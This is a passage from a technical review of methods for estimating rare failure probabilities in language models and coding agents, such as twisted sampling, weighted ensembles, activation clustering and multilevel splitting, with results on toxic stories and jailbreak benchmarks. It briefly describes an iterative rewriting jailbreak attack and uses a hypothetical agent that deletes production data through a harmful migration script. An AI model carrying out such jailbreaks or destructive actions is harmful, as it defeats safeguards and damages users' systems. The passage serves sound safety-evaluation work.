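|---|---|---|---|
| Twist after a key search | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Twist after ordinary work | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
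| Average weight, first step | 1 | 0.0109 | 0.0019 |
| Prefixes with a key search after copying | 100 | 917 | 526 |
| Ordinary prefixes after copying | 900 | 83 | 474 |
| Failures | 10.9 | 91.8 | 53.1 |
| Average weight, second step | 0.0109 | 1 | 5.74 |
| Estimate | 0.0109 | 0.0109 | 0.0109 |
| Relative error of one run | 30% | 31% | 19% |

All three estimates are correct on average. Although the exact twist produces eight times as many failures as ordinary sampling, its estimate is no more precise, and the wrong twist gives a more precise estimate than either (last row).

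This happens because of the few failures that follow ordinary work. The exact twist leaves only 83 ordinary prefixes, and in about 8 percent of runs one of them fails. That prefix has a weight of 1/0.001, or 1,000, so its failure roughly doubles the estimate. The third twist keeps 474 ordinary prefixes. More runs include a failure among these, but each such failure adds only about 17 percent to the estimate.

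This agrees with the allocation rule from weighted ensembles, where a group's share of the copies depends on both its danger and how much randomness is still to come. With one risky action left and small probabilities, the best twist is close to the square root of h. The third twist has exactly that ratio, since a hundredfold difference in h becomes a tenfold difference in the twist. In the theory, an "optimal" twist gives prefixes the same distribution as the beginnings of real failures, but it doesn't minimize the error for every use.

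*Foresight* also raises its classifier's odds to a power, but uses a power of one or more to sharpen log-odds that are too small. In the table, a power of one half would be best, so an evaluator who uses a classifier as a weight should test different powers on trial runs.

### Weights, proposals and splitting scores

The remaining error in the exact column arises because the agent still chooses its own actions. The twist can influence those choices too. Zhao and colleagues call this the twist-induced proposal:

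q(sₜ | s₁:ₜ₋₁) ∝ p₀(sₜ | s₁:ₜ₋₁) ψₜ(s₁:ₜ).

In the example, the exact twist makes the agent search for a key with probability 0.01/0.0109, or 92 percent, and then delete the data every time. The weight is 0.0109 at the first step and 1 at the second, whatever the agent does, so a single trajectory gives the right answer with no variance.

This requires the evaluator to have the model's probability and a twist value for every possible next token. Zhao and colleagues build their twist so that one pass through a network gives all the twist values. The failure test may need a separate classifier, so they use an approximation to the test when choosing the last token, then adjust the weight to correct for the difference.

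Using the twist only as a weight is less demanding, because the unmodified model generates all the text and the evaluator calculates a twist value for each prefix only at resampling steps. The size of these values still matters. If the twist wrongly rates one prefix a million times higher than the others, that prefix takes nearly all the places in the resampled set.

Splitting uses only the order of the scores, so an adaptive run would behave the same with the exact twist and the third twist in the table. This helps when a model is trained on few failures, since it is more likely to get the order right than the ratios. However, splitting can't make the final unlikely action any more likely, so failures that happen in a single step still take a lot of compute to estimate.

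### From tokens to agent actions

In the language-model setting, the next state is simply the old text with a token added. An agent's next state also depends on the environment's response. For a prefix x, an action a and a response o, the weight becomes

w = [P(a | x) / q(a | x)] × [ψ(x, a, o) / ψ(x)].

The real test environment produces the response whichever distribution the action came from, so an evaluator can use a twist without knowing the environment's probabilities, such as how likely a tool is to return an error or a reviewer is to approve a script. The evaluator must still restore files, databases and sessions for each copy, as in ordinary splitting.

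Zero variance is no longer guaranteed, though. In the earlier example, a harmful script on route B had a 0.2 chance of passing review. A proposal can make the agent write such a script more often, but it can't influence the review, so the review's outcome stays random even with the exact twist.

Proposals also become riskier when actions are long. One command and the reasoning before it may take hundreds of tokens, and the ratio P(a | x)/q(a | x) is the product of the ratios for each token. If each of 300 tokens has a ratio of 0.98, the product is about 0.002. If a model's developer doesn't release token probabilities, the evaluator can't calculate the ratio. Weighting and splitting still work, because they use the agent's own choices, which need no correction.

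Zhao and colleagues allow resampling at selected steps instead of after every token, and multiply the weights together between those steps. For an agent, natural times to resample are after a tool responds or just before a command takes effect. The twist then only has to be accurate at those times.

### Contrastive twist learning

Zhao and colleagues train the twist by comparing two groups of prefixes, a method they call contrastive twist learning. The first group contains the beginnings of texts from the target distribution, which for a failure test are real failures. The second contains prefixes that the current twist, combined with the model, makes likely. Training raises the twist's value on the first group and lowers it on the second until the two groups match.

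Formally, it minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target's prefixes to the twisted ones, summed over all steps. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on the direction. In this direction, the penalty is large when the twist gives little probability to prefixes that lead to failure. Zhao and colleagues chose this direction in the hope that an inaccurate twist at an early step would not discard partial sequences that later turn out well.

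The method needs samples from the target, which are hard to get when failures are rare. If failures are common enough, the evaluator can generate texts and keep those that fail. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues use the twist itself to generate candidates and weight them by the true φ. But for a yes-or-no failure, if no candidate in a batch fails, every weight is zero and the batch provides no target samples.

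A graded φ gives some signal earlier. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues set φ to a classifier's probability that a story is toxic, so a slightly toxic story counts for more than a harmless one. But Z then becomes an average toxicity probability, so the evaluator must return to the yes-or-no test for the final estimate.

### Bounds on both sides

The same paper gives a way to check the estimate of log Z. On average, the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is never above the logarithm of the true value, so averaging log estimates over many runs gives a lower bound on log Z. For example, an estimator that returns half the true value or one and a half times the true value, equally often, is unbiased, but its average logarithm is 0.14 too low.

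For the upper bound, the evaluator needs one exact sample from the target, which is a real failure drawn with probability proportional to how often the agent produces it. The evaluator includes this sample among the run's K sequences and keeps at least one copy of it through every resampling. The average logarithm of the estimates from such runs is at or above log Z. Both bounds approach log Z as K grows. If they are 0.2 apart, the failure probability is known to within a factor of about 1.2, apart from noise in the two averages.

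A good twist function brings the lower and upper bounds close together, whereas ordinary sampling leaves them far apart when failures are rare. With 1,000 trajectories and a failure probability of one in a million, nearly every estimate is zero, so there is no useful lower bound. Adding a known failure makes the observed fraction of failures at least one in a thousand, so the upper bound is about a thousand times too high.

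Exact samples are scarce when failures are rare. If one trajectory in a million fails, getting one exact sample takes a million trajectories on average. A transcript from a known incident doesn't count, because it comes from a different agent or situation, and neither does a failure that a tester provoked with special prompts. One exact sample may also be too few. Suppose nine-tenths of failures follow route A, a tenth follow route B, and the twist undervalues route B. A single sample will then miss the problem nine times out of ten.

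### Results from 2024 and 2026

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories, the 33-million-parameter story model also used in the weighted ensemble experiments. The rare event was a story that a classifier scored as more than 99 percent likely to be toxic, and finding one by ordinary sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Simple importance sampling with the unmodified model generally found none. Adding resampling with a learned twist eventually gave tight upper and lower bounds. Using the twist as the proposal gave tight bounds with orders of magnitude fewer samples, and resampling then made no visible difference.

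They also compared learning methods on three tasks: toxic stories with the graded rating, one-star product reviews from GPT-2 Medium, and filling in 15 tokens before a given ending. The table gives the KL divergence from the target to each sampler. Lower is better, and a high value means that the sampler gives too little probability to outputs it should produce.

| Method | What it learns from | Toxic stories | Bad reviews | Infilling |
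|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist | Target prefixes against twisted ones | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | The recursion between steps | 1.42 | 0.81 | 14.96 |
| SIXO | Target prefixes against ordinary ones | 1.98 | 0.59 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE | Outcome labels on prefixes | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |
| DPG | Fine-tuning toward target samples | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |
| PPO | Fine-tuning on a reward | 1.32 | 0.87 | 14.07 |

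FUDGE is essentially the outcome classifier described at the start of this section, and SIXO is the balanced one. The contrastive twist did best on the first two tasks. Zhao and colleagues chose to train with approximate target samples on both, although ordinary sampling could have supplied exact ones. On infilling, where exact samples were available for training, the fine-tuned DPG model clearly did best. They therefore suggest DPG when exact samples are available and contrastive learning when training relies on approximate ones.

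Later results are less favourable. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared methods for sampling rare behaviours from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small modern model. They generated a billion responses of up to 50 tokens to 20 prompts and labelled them with simple text rules, such as whether a response contains a profane word. From these they built 21 tasks, whose target behaviours have probabilities from one in ten to one in 100,000. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, they gave each method only a yes-or-no label per response, which is also what a database comparison gives.

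No earlier training method, including contrastive twists, was more efficient than collecting real examples by ordinary sampling and fine-tuning the model on them. High divergences usually came from training runs that failed on the rarest tasks because they found too few examples to learn from. Fine-tuning needed about a million model calls per task to match methods that only write a suitable prompt. It can also run short of examples, since a million ordinary responses contain about ten when the probability is one in 100,000.

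This leaves open how useful a twist is for splitting, because the benchmark measures how well a method imitates the full distribution of a behaviour, which is harder than ranking prefixes, and its short responses involve no tools. But coding-agent failures at one in a million would be ten times rarer than the benchmark's hardest task and take far more compute to sample. A twist trained on yes-or-no labels alone probably wouldn't do better on those failures.

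### Learning through progressively rarer events

Training can start with an easier event. Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng did this in August 2026 with Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, which estimates the probability of rare harmful outputs. According to Xun and colleagues, the method uses a classifier's score as a curriculum, training twists by contrastive learning toward samples with progressively higher scores.

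The arithmetic resembles that of splitting. Suppose a tenth of ordinary samples pass the first threshold, and a tenth of the samples that pass each threshold also pass the next. The first 1,000 ordinary samples then provide about 100 positive examples for training the first twist. If that twist makes most new samples pass the first threshold, about 100 of the next 1,000 will pass the second and can train the next twist. After six rounds, about 6,000 samples will have produced about 100 examples of a one-in-a-million event. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million samples to produce as many. Real twists are imperfect, so 6,000 is a best-case figure.

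The curriculum needs a score with useful values between "harmless" and "failed". Xun and colleagues left the method out of their benchmark because most of the behaviours that interest them either happen or don't. For the coding agent, the evaluator would have to supply milestones, a judge's ratings or a broader definition of failure. The learned twist would then depend on the quality of that score.

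*Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* addresses the same shortage by repeatedly refining the model to make the desired outputs more likely. It finds that twists are hard to learn when those outputs are unlikely under the model. An evaluator who used this approach would still have to weight the results by the original agent's probabilities, since the refined model has a different failure rate.

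### How early errors carry forward

When twists are trained in stages, each one helps choose the training examples for the next, so an early mistake can grow. Suppose 4 of the first 100 positive examples involve an unusual kind of migration script, and each new twist halves the share of such scripts among the samples. After three rounds, the expected number in 100 examples is 0.5, and there is about a 60 percent chance that none appear. If none do, the next twist is trained without any examples that would lead it to give these scripts a high value.

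Importance weights correct for this halving by making each remaining example count for more, but this works only if some examples remain. In theory, the direction of the KL divergence penalises a twist for neglecting part of the target, but the training program can calculate that penalty only on the samples it has, so it doesn't help when the examples are missing. Training longer on the same examples makes the twist more confident about them.

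An early error matters less if every round also includes some ordinary samples and some from earlier twists. These samples can bring a neglected kind of prefix back into the training data, although only at close to its natural frequency.

### Fresh samples for the final estimate

After training, the evaluator should fix the twist and draw new samples for the estimate. The proof of unbiasedness assumes that the twist doesn't depend on random choices made later in the run. Training the twist on the outcomes of the same trajectories used for the estimate breaks this assumption.

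Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 prefixes, each with h = 0.001 and one saved ending, and exactly one of those endings is a failure. A large network memorises it and gives its prefix a twist of 1 and every other prefix 0.0001. If the evaluator reuses the saved endings, resampling produces about 909 copies of the failed trajectory. The estimate is 0.001, which happens to be right, but it is based on a single failure, and the copies make it look better supported than it is. A different set of 1,000 saved endings could easily have contained no failures or three.

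The problem appears on fresh samples, where the memorised prefix is unlikely to occur again. Every new prefix then gets a twist of 0.0001, so the run does no better than ordinary sampling. A twist that had learned something general about dangerous prefixes would still produce extra failures.

When Liu and colleagues ran twisted sampling as a baseline for weighted ensembles, they used separate samples for training and estimation. They used 10,240 samples for training and 4,096 for the estimate on toxic stories, and 768 and 256 on jailbreaks. Training thus took 71 and 75 percent of the samples, which any comparison with untrained splitting has to include. Yes-or-no labels can provide little to train on when failures are this rare. At the 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ rate of their rare toxic-story prompt, 10,240 stories from the unmodified model would have only about a 12 percent chance of including even one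 toxic story.

As with a judge's rubric, the evaluator should use trial runs to choose between candidate twists before starting the run that produces the estimate. The evaluator can reuse the trained twist in many such runs without retraining it, as long as the agent and the test environment stay the same.

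## Scores read from a model's internal activations

Training a twist requires examples of failure, which the evaluator rarely has. The language model under test may already compute some of the information a twist would provide. As the model reads each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations or a hidden representation. The model calculates the probabilities of the next token from the last layer's list. An evaluator with access to the network can save these numbers at each checkpoint and use them to decide which prefixes to copy.

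### Why activations might reveal a failure early

When a model writes plain text, its activations are a fixed function of the prompt and the text so far, so they contain no extra information. Their advantage is that the network has already processed the text to predict what comes next. Suppose two story openings contain no toxic words, but one is building up to a cruel scene. A toxicity classifier scores both near zero, but the activations may differ because the model assigns different probabilities to the sentences that could follow.

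Liu and colleagues base their method on earlier studies that found signals of a response's safety in a model's activations soon after the response began. The activations don't have to estimate h, the probability of eventual failure, as long as prefixes with similar activations tend to have similar values of h.

Activations can't reflect anything missing from the transcript, such as a harmful migration script waiting in a release queue.

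### From activations to bins and levels

An activation vector can have thousands of numbers, so the evaluator needs a rule for turning it into a bin or a score. Liu and colleagues use k-means clustering, which places k centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Each group becomes a bin. The method needs no training and no examples of failure, and the bins have no order, which suits weighted ensemble sampling.

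A prefix's activations are summarised in several ways: the vector for the latest token at a chosen layer, the average vector over all tokens generated so far, or either of these joined to the matching vector from the final layer. The algorithm uses the activations only at the early checkpoints. At a checkpoint fixed in advance, it switches to bins based on the terminal scorer, which becomes more informative as the text grows. Switching introduces no bias, because the proof of unbiasedness allows a different binning rule at every checkpoint.

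The number of clusters affects how the copies are distributed. Liu and colleagues prove that dividing bins more finely can't increase the lowest achievable variance if the evaluator then redistributes the copies optimally. But the optimal distribution depends on h, so their experiments give every occupied bin about the same number of copies. In the earlier example with two bins, the prefixes that involved a production key got half the copies. If k-means divides the ordinary prefixes into nine clusters and puts the prefixes with a key in a tenth, the share for prefixes with a key falls to 10 percent. Those prefixes might not even get their own cluster, since k-means tends to place centres where most of the vectors are.

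Threshold-based splitting needs an ordered score. An evaluator with some examples of failure can measure each vector's distance from them and set levels on that distance, as SCARCE does.

### Toxic stories

The main test used the rare toxic-story prompt, whose reference probability is 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each weighted ensemble run used 14,336 stories. For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran twisted sequential Monte Carlo and LMTailRisk, the importance-sampling method from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, with the same total budget, including training. In the table, spread is the standard deviation across runs, and estimates and spreads are in units of 10⁻⁵. An efficiency of 2 means that ordinary sampling would need twice as many stories for the same precision.

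| Guide | Average estimate | Spread | Runs returning zero | Toxic share of final stories | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal scorer throughout | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 97.3% | 0.38 |
| Random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| Layer 4, average of all tokens, then scorer | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 76.7% | 2.16 |
| Layer 3 joined to final layer, latest token, then scorer | 1.25 | 2.07 | 5.9% | 53.8% | 2.02 |
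| Layer 3, latest token, then scorer | 1.19 | 2.93 | 8.8% | 54.0% | 1.01 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 44.7% | 0.47 |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 45.0% | 0.63 |

The paper gives no efficiency for the last two methods, so those values come from applying its formula to their spreads.

The terminal scorer used alone did worse than ordinary sampling, even though 97.3 percent of its final stories were toxic. This is probably because it copied almost at random at the early checkpoints and then made many copies of a few toxic lines of descent. The problem didn't show up in the paper's effective sample size either, a common measure of how much information a weighted sample contains. The terminal scorer had an effective sample size of 751 and the best activation guide had 752, although their efficiencies differed by a factor of almost six.

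Liu and colleagues traced the difference to particular checkpoints. For each prefix, they divided the total final weight of its toxic descendants by its own weight, which gives an unbiased estimate of the prefix's h. They then measured how much these estimates varied within each bin. At most checkpoints, the bins based on activations contributed much less variance than the bins based on the terminal scorer.

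The paper says these results come from 40 runs, but 2.9 percent of 40 runs can't have returned zero, because one run is 2.5 percent and two are 5 percent. Every weighted ensemble percentage fits 34 runs, with one, two, three or 31 returning zero. LMTailRisk's 10.9 percent fits seven runs out of 64, and the twisted method's 12.5 percent fits five out of 40 or eight out of 64, so the methods may have had different numbers of runs.

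The spread across runs is better evidence that activations helped than the averages are. The paper reports an error of 49.7 percent for the terminal scorer's average and 4.2 percent for the best activation guide's, but chance could explain both. Over 34 runs, the terminal scorer's average has a standard error of about 0.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than its distance from the reference. The reference was estimated from 13 toxic stories and has a standard error of about 28 percent.

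Even with the best guide, estimates from single runs were very imprecise. Their spread was 161 percent of the reference probability, compared with about 237 percent for estimates from 14,336 ordinary samples. Reducing the error to 10 percent would take about 260 runs and 3.7 million stories, while ordinary sampling would need about 8 million stories. The guide made a larger difference to the share of runs returning zero, which fell from an expected 84 percent under ordinary sampling to 2.9 percent, but a run that finds at least one toxic story can still give an estimate far from the truth.

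Efficiency also depended on the choice of activations. The latest token at layer 3 gave no real gain over ordinary sampling, while the average over all tokens at layer 4 doubled the efficiency. Liu and colleagues selected these configurations from a larger set they had tried, so the 2.16 figure probably overstates what an evaluator could expect from a configuration chosen in advance. Across all their story prompts, the final layer's average over all generated tokens was comparatively reliable, and they kept that choice for the next experiment.

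### Jailbreak prompts

The second test used much larger models and harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B in three categories of harm. Each method had five runs of 1,024 samples, and the number after each ± is the spread across runs. The reference values come from 10,000 ordinary samples. The last row, which is not in the paper, follows from the formula for the standard deviation of a sampled proportion.

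| Method | Illegal goods | Disinformation | Hate and harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.0025 | 0.0259 | 0.0379 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 0 ± 0 | 0.0118 ± 0.0054 | 0.0079 ± 0.0042 |
| LMTailRisk | 0.0057 ± 0.0013 | 0.0179 ± 0.0063 | 0.0213 ± 0.0072 |
| Weighted ensemble, terminal scorer | 0.0040 ± 0.0015 | 0.0177 ± 0.0041 | 0.0206 ± 0.0118 |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then scorer | 0.0031 ± 0.0007 | 0.0223 ± 0.0052 | 0.0319 ± 0.0076 |
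| Ordinary sampling, expected | 0.0025 ± 0.0016 | 0.0259 ± 0.0050 | 0.0379 ± 0.0060 |

For illegal goods, the twisted method returned zero in all five runs. A run of 1,024 ordinary samples would contain about 2.6 successful jailbreaks on average, and the chance of five such runs all containing none is about three in a million. Part of the explanation is that the twisted method used 768 of its 1,024 samples for training, leaving 256 per run. But even if the twist had no effect, the chance of no jailbreaks in those remaining samples across all five runs would be only about 4 percent, so the training probably made the method worse at finding jailbreaks in this case.

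Liu and colleagues chose the settings for the competing methods as well as their own. The twisted method's developers might have found settings that gave better results, so its results in the table are weak evidence against twisted sampling in general.

Activation scores gave the average closest to the reference in all three categories, but they did not consistently improve on ordinary sampling. The spread of their estimates was less than half that expected from ordinary sampling on illegal goods, about the same on disinformation, and larger on hate and harassment. This pattern is plausible because splitting helps less when an event is already fairly common, but five runs are too few to measure spread well. In the two more common categories, all four methods averaged below the reference, by 14 to 79 percent.

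The activation guide needs no training stage, and Liu and colleagues report that weighted ensemble runs took less time than the competing methods on comparable hardware.

### SCARCE: distance to known failures

Clusters group similar prefixes but do not show which group is closer to failure. Wang and colleagues use labelled examples of failures and normal behaviour to measure closeness to failure. In their method, SCARCE, an encoder network turns each input or response into a vector, and a formula called a geometric ruler scores how close the vector is to the failures. SCARCE uses these scores to set the levels in subset simulation.

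They tested several families of rulers. The simplest measures the distance to the average failure. A more elaborate one, the Mahalanobis distance, also allows for the shape of the cloud of failures. In its standard form it is

d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)],

where z is the vector being scored, μ is the average failure vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the failures spread out around that average. A difference in a direction where failures vary widely therefore counts for less than the same difference in a direction where they hardly vary. Other rulers use the nearest labelled examples, the angle between vectors, a boundary drawn around the failures, or a vector's position along a single line.

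For a progress score to be good, the share of true failures among samples above a threshold must rise as the threshold rises. The evaluator must also be able to build the score in advance from labelled examples, without needing new labels during the run.

The first test used a classifier of handwritten digits, and a failure meant that small changes to an image changed the classifier's answer. The average failure probability was about 0.0040. SCARCE's best scores estimated this almost exactly, while conventional subset simulation gave 0.0096. The average error was about 400 to 500 times smaller with SCARCE. Scores built around failures did better than those built around normal images, which is a problem for evaluators who have few known failures.

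For jailbreaks, Wang and colleagues took the activations from the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, instead of the model under attack. They averaged the judge's last layer over a response to get 4,096 numbers and used a small network to compress these to 64. The best ruler was the position along the first principal component, the direction in which the vectors vary most. Its mean relative error was 2.6 percent. The Mahalanobis ruler, one of the top five on digits, had an error of 56.6 percent, so a ruler's accuracy does not always carry over to a new setting.

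The 2.6 percent is much smaller than the uncertainty in the references. Their bootstrap ranges, found by recalculating each estimate many times on random resamples of the same data, extended 27.9 percent on average to either side. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the result as agreement within the references' uncertainty, not as recovery of the true probabilities.

The jailbreaks were also more common than the target probabilities suggest. The attack, in which one model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, succeeded 5 to 25 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues multiplied these rates by an assumed fraction of hostile users, as low as one in 1,000, to get rare-event probabilities. This tests whether the arithmetic works for small probabilities, but not whether the score can help find a kind of jailbreak that almost never happens.

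Much of the accuracy also depends on the correction for precision and recall. The best version set its threshold at the 75th percentile of the known failures' scores, which leaves about three-quarters of those failures below it. The correction accounts for them by multiplying the estimate by precision divided by recall. If 90 percent of the responses above the threshold were real jailbreaks, the multiplier would be 0.9/0.25, or 3.6. When Wang and colleagues used the same activation-based score on a different style of attack, the error was about 42 percent with the original correction and 2.93 percent after they recalculated the correction with labels from the new attack.

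### Choosing a ruler without a reference

When no reference probability is available, Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the ruler with the highest value of

KL(p_good ‖ p_bad) = Σ p_good(s) log [p_good(s) / p_bad(s)],

where p_good(s) and p_bad(s) are the shares of normal examples and failures that get the score s. They interpret a high value as a sign that few normal responses leak into the high-scoring region.

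A simple calculation suggests that the criterion depends more on how many failures score low than on how many normal responses score high. Suppose scores are only high or low, 1 percent of normal responses score high, and 10 percent of failures score low. With natural logarithms, the criterion equals 2.22. Reducing the share of normal responses that score high to 0.1 percent raises it only to 2.29, whereas reducing the share of failures that score low to 1 percent raises it to 4.50. This is useful for splitting, where missed failures do more damage than false alarms, but the criterion can be calculated only from failures that someone has already labelled.

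The criterion's ranking of six families of rulers had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with their ranking by accuracy (1 would be perfect agreement). Five symmetric measures of the difference between the two distributions reached at most 0.09. With only six families, a random ordering would do at least as well about 3 percent of the time, and Wang and colleagues compared 14 criteria, which makes a chance match more likely. They call the evidence preliminary.

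### GA-AMLS: splitting among the activations themselves

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses activations more directly. Its method, GA-AMLS, estimates how often random prompts make a rare target token the model's top choice for the next token. The score of an activation vector u is

s(u) = zₜ(u) − max zⱼ(u), over all tokens j other than t,

where zⱼ(u) is the model's raw preference for token j and t is the target. The score is negative while another token leads and reaches zero when the target catches up.

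The algorithm has four steps.

1. It collects activations from ordinary prompts, rescales them so that no few directions dominate, and fits a probability distribution to them.
2. It draws 2,000 vectors from the fitted distribution, sets a level from their scores, discards the vectors below the level and copies the survivors.
3. It moves each copy through a series of small random steps and rejects any step that would take it below the level. The gradient of the fitted distribution keeps the vectors close to typical activations.
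4. It repeats the second and third steps, starting from the moved copies, until the level reaches zero, and multiplies the surviving fractions.

GA-AMLS estimates a probability under a fitted distribution, which may not match the one that real prompts produce. A poor fit changes the probability being estimated, and more runs can't correct this. In weighted ensemble sampling, by contrast, using activations poorly increases the variance but leaves the estimator unbiased.

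The fit matters most in the tails, because a rare token requires unusual activations. By default, the method uses a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which makes extreme values more likely than a Gaussian (bell curve) does. The probability of a value at least six standard deviations above the mean is about one in a billion under a Gaussian and three in 10,000 under this Student-t distribution. Small differences in the assumed tails can therefore change an estimate by several orders of magnitude.

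The paper demonstrates this with 12 target tokens on its hardest set of prompts. The estimate was at least 1,000 times too low for one of the 12 tokens with the default distribution, and for 11 with a Gaussian. Tails heavier than the default's, with three degrees of freedom, removed these failures, as did a version of the default in which the different directions could take extreme values together. The effect was small on two easier sets of prompts, so an evaluator who tested the method only on easy cases could miss the problem.

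Repeated runs didn't reveal the error either. For a given token, the typical spread between runs was at most about 26 percent, but the errors varied from token to token by a factor of between 5 and more than 1,000. The random steps also appeared to explore each level well, which suggests that the fitted distribution caused the error.

GA-AMLS gave nonzero estimates in many cases where methods that search through actual prompts returned zero. QLD, its main competitor in activation space, tended to overestimate, and which of the two scored better depended on how heavily the comparison penalised underestimates. GA-AMLS took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD. Some of the vectors GA-AMLS finds may not correspond to any possible prompt, in which case its estimate includes failures that no user could cause.

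### From short texts to coding agents

All these methods need access to some model's activations. The developer of a coding agent can read the agent's activations, but an outside evaluator who can only send it requests cannot. Liu and colleagues suggest running the text through a separate open model and clustering that model's activations. SCARCE's use of a judge's activations gives this idea some support. However, the substitute model has to process the whole transcript, and its activations reflect its own predictions rather than the agent's.

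The experiments also used much simpler text than an agent's transcript. Liu and colleagues scored stories and single responses, Wang and colleagues scored responses in a conversation, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* studied single tokens from models with one to four layers. A coding agent's transcript may run to 50,000 tokens. If a production key takes up 20 of them, those tokens contribute 0.04 percent of an average over the whole transcript. A score computed from only the latest token avoids this dilution but may mostly reflect the current command. An evaluator could instead save activations at chosen moments, such as just before each tool call, but none of these experiments tested that.

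Clusters may also separate prefixes by activity rather than danger. Among 1,000 agents at step 30, some will be reading logs, some writing tests and some editing configuration files. These differences are probably much larger than the difference between a safe edit and a harmful one, so k-means clusters could be little better than random bins.

Toxicity and compliance with a harmful request are properties of the text itself, which may be why activations separate them fairly well. On route B, the harm comes from a side effect of a script that otherwise looks like good work. If the model's activations don't reflect that side effect, harmful and harmless scripts will have similar vectors and fall into the same bin. An evaluator could check this by comparing activations for both kinds of script, but would already need examples of harmful ones.

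## How a missed failure route lowers the estimate

A score that puts harmful and harmless scripts in the same bin, or never rises on route B, can lower the estimate in two ways. The algorithm may leave route B failures out of the count, which makes the estimate too low on average, and adding trajectories doesn't help. Or it may count every failure with the correct weight but seldom produce one by route B. The estimate is then right on average, but most runs come out low and a few come out far too high.

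A single low estimate doesn't reveal whether the program omitted a failure route or rarely sampled it. An evaluator can fix an omission by changing the program, but needs a better score or many more starting trajectories to fix rare sampling.

### Failures the estimator never counts

The worked run in the first section based its estimate on the 95 failures from its last stage. That is correct only if every failure passes all five levels. Suppose one of the 888 trajectories that never reached level 1 had deleted the data through a migration script. A program that applies the failure test only to continuations from level 5 would not count that trajectory as a failure.

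To include it, the program has to test every finished trajectory and weight each failure by the number of levels it passed. With 1,000 starts and tenfold copying, the estimate becomes

Σ Fₖ / (1,000 × 10ᵏ), for k = 0 to 5,

where Fₖ is the number of failures among trajectories that passed exactly k levels before failing. Each of the 95 failures from the last stage adds 10⁻⁸. A failure that passed no levels adds 0.001, a hundred thousand times as much. Giving the top score to any trajectory that has failed leads to the same result. The trajectory jumps over all five levels, and its 100,000 copies each add 10⁻⁸. The copies need no simulation because the data are already gone.

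Adaptive splitting involves the same choice. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2018) defines an estimator that adds up the failures among all the trajectories the algorithm ever generated. A discarded trajectory keeps the weight it had when the algorithm discarded it. The paper also gives a version that counts only the final population, so the program can delete the other trajectories from memory. This version is safe only if every failure lies above the top threshold. Otherwise, the program may delete a trajectory that has already failed.

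Suppose route A has a probability of 10⁻⁶, as in the worked run, and route B has a probability of 10⁻⁵. The true failure probability is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If the program leaves out route B, its estimates average 10⁻⁶, one eleventh of the true value. With a million starts instead of 1,000, the estimates would cluster much more tightly around 10⁻⁶, but their average would stay the same.

The estimate can also leave out failures if the algorithm always removes prefixes with low scores, gives them a twist of zero, or assigns no copies to their bin. The closest evidence on agents comes from tests by Højmark and colleagues, in which the milestone method produced underestimates, though the tests concerned common successes rather than rare failures.

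### Bias from the handling of ties

Even with a perfect score, a small mistake in the algorithm can bias the estimate. Bréhier and colleagues tested this on a point that moves randomly along a line while drifting downward. The rare event was reaching an upper barrier before a lower one. Any score that increases along the line puts positions in the right order, so the choice of score couldn't cause an error.

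Bréhier and colleagues ran the correct algorithm with several population sizes, and it gave a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ each time. They then tested two versions that handled ties differently. The first replaced exactly one trajectory per round, even when several tied for the lowest score. Its average over six million runs was 1.4 × 10⁻¹², about 86 times too low. The second could also copy trajectories that only equalled the current level, and its average was about half the true value. They attribute the low values to extra rounds, since each round multiplies the estimate by a factor below one.

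They chose a large time step to make ties common, and the bias disappears as the step shrinks. For an agent with whole-number scores, ties are common anyway, and the evaluator can't remove them that way. The error could also make the estimate too high. If 890 of 1,000 trajectories tie at zero, a program that removes them one at a time and multiplies by 0.999 each time ends up with a factor of 0.41 instead of 0.11, almost four times too high.

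### The conditions for an unbiased estimate

Earlier proofs that adaptive splitting is unbiased covered an idealised version in which the score was h, the probability of eventual failure. Bréhier and colleagues prove it for any score, any number of trajectories and any minimum number replaced per round. In the terms of an agent evaluation, their theorem requires that:

- every copy continues from its branch point as the original agent would have, with fresh randomness;
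- the algorithm sets levels, chooses copies and decides when to stop using only what the trajectories have revealed up to the current level;
- it divides the weight of each prefix by the expected number of copies, which must be above zero;
- the run ends after finitely many rounds, and either the number of rounds has a fixed limit or the weights always sum to one.

The third condition allows the algorithm to remove prefixes at random but never with certainty, because certain removal would leave no survivors to carry the removed prefixes' weight.

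The proof tracks the expected value of the final estimate, given the run so far. Copying doesn't change this value on average, because the weights compensate for the number of copies. Simulating a new ending doesn't change it on average either, because the new ending has the same distribution as the one it replaces. The expected value starts at the true failure probability, so the final estimate equals that probability on average.

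For agents, the first condition is probably the hardest to meet. If a restored test environment contains an expired login session, the copies may fail to connect to production when the original agent would have succeeded. This would bias the estimate even if the weights were correct.

Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for weighted ensembles. For any binning rule and any finite number of prefixes N,

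E[p̂] = p,

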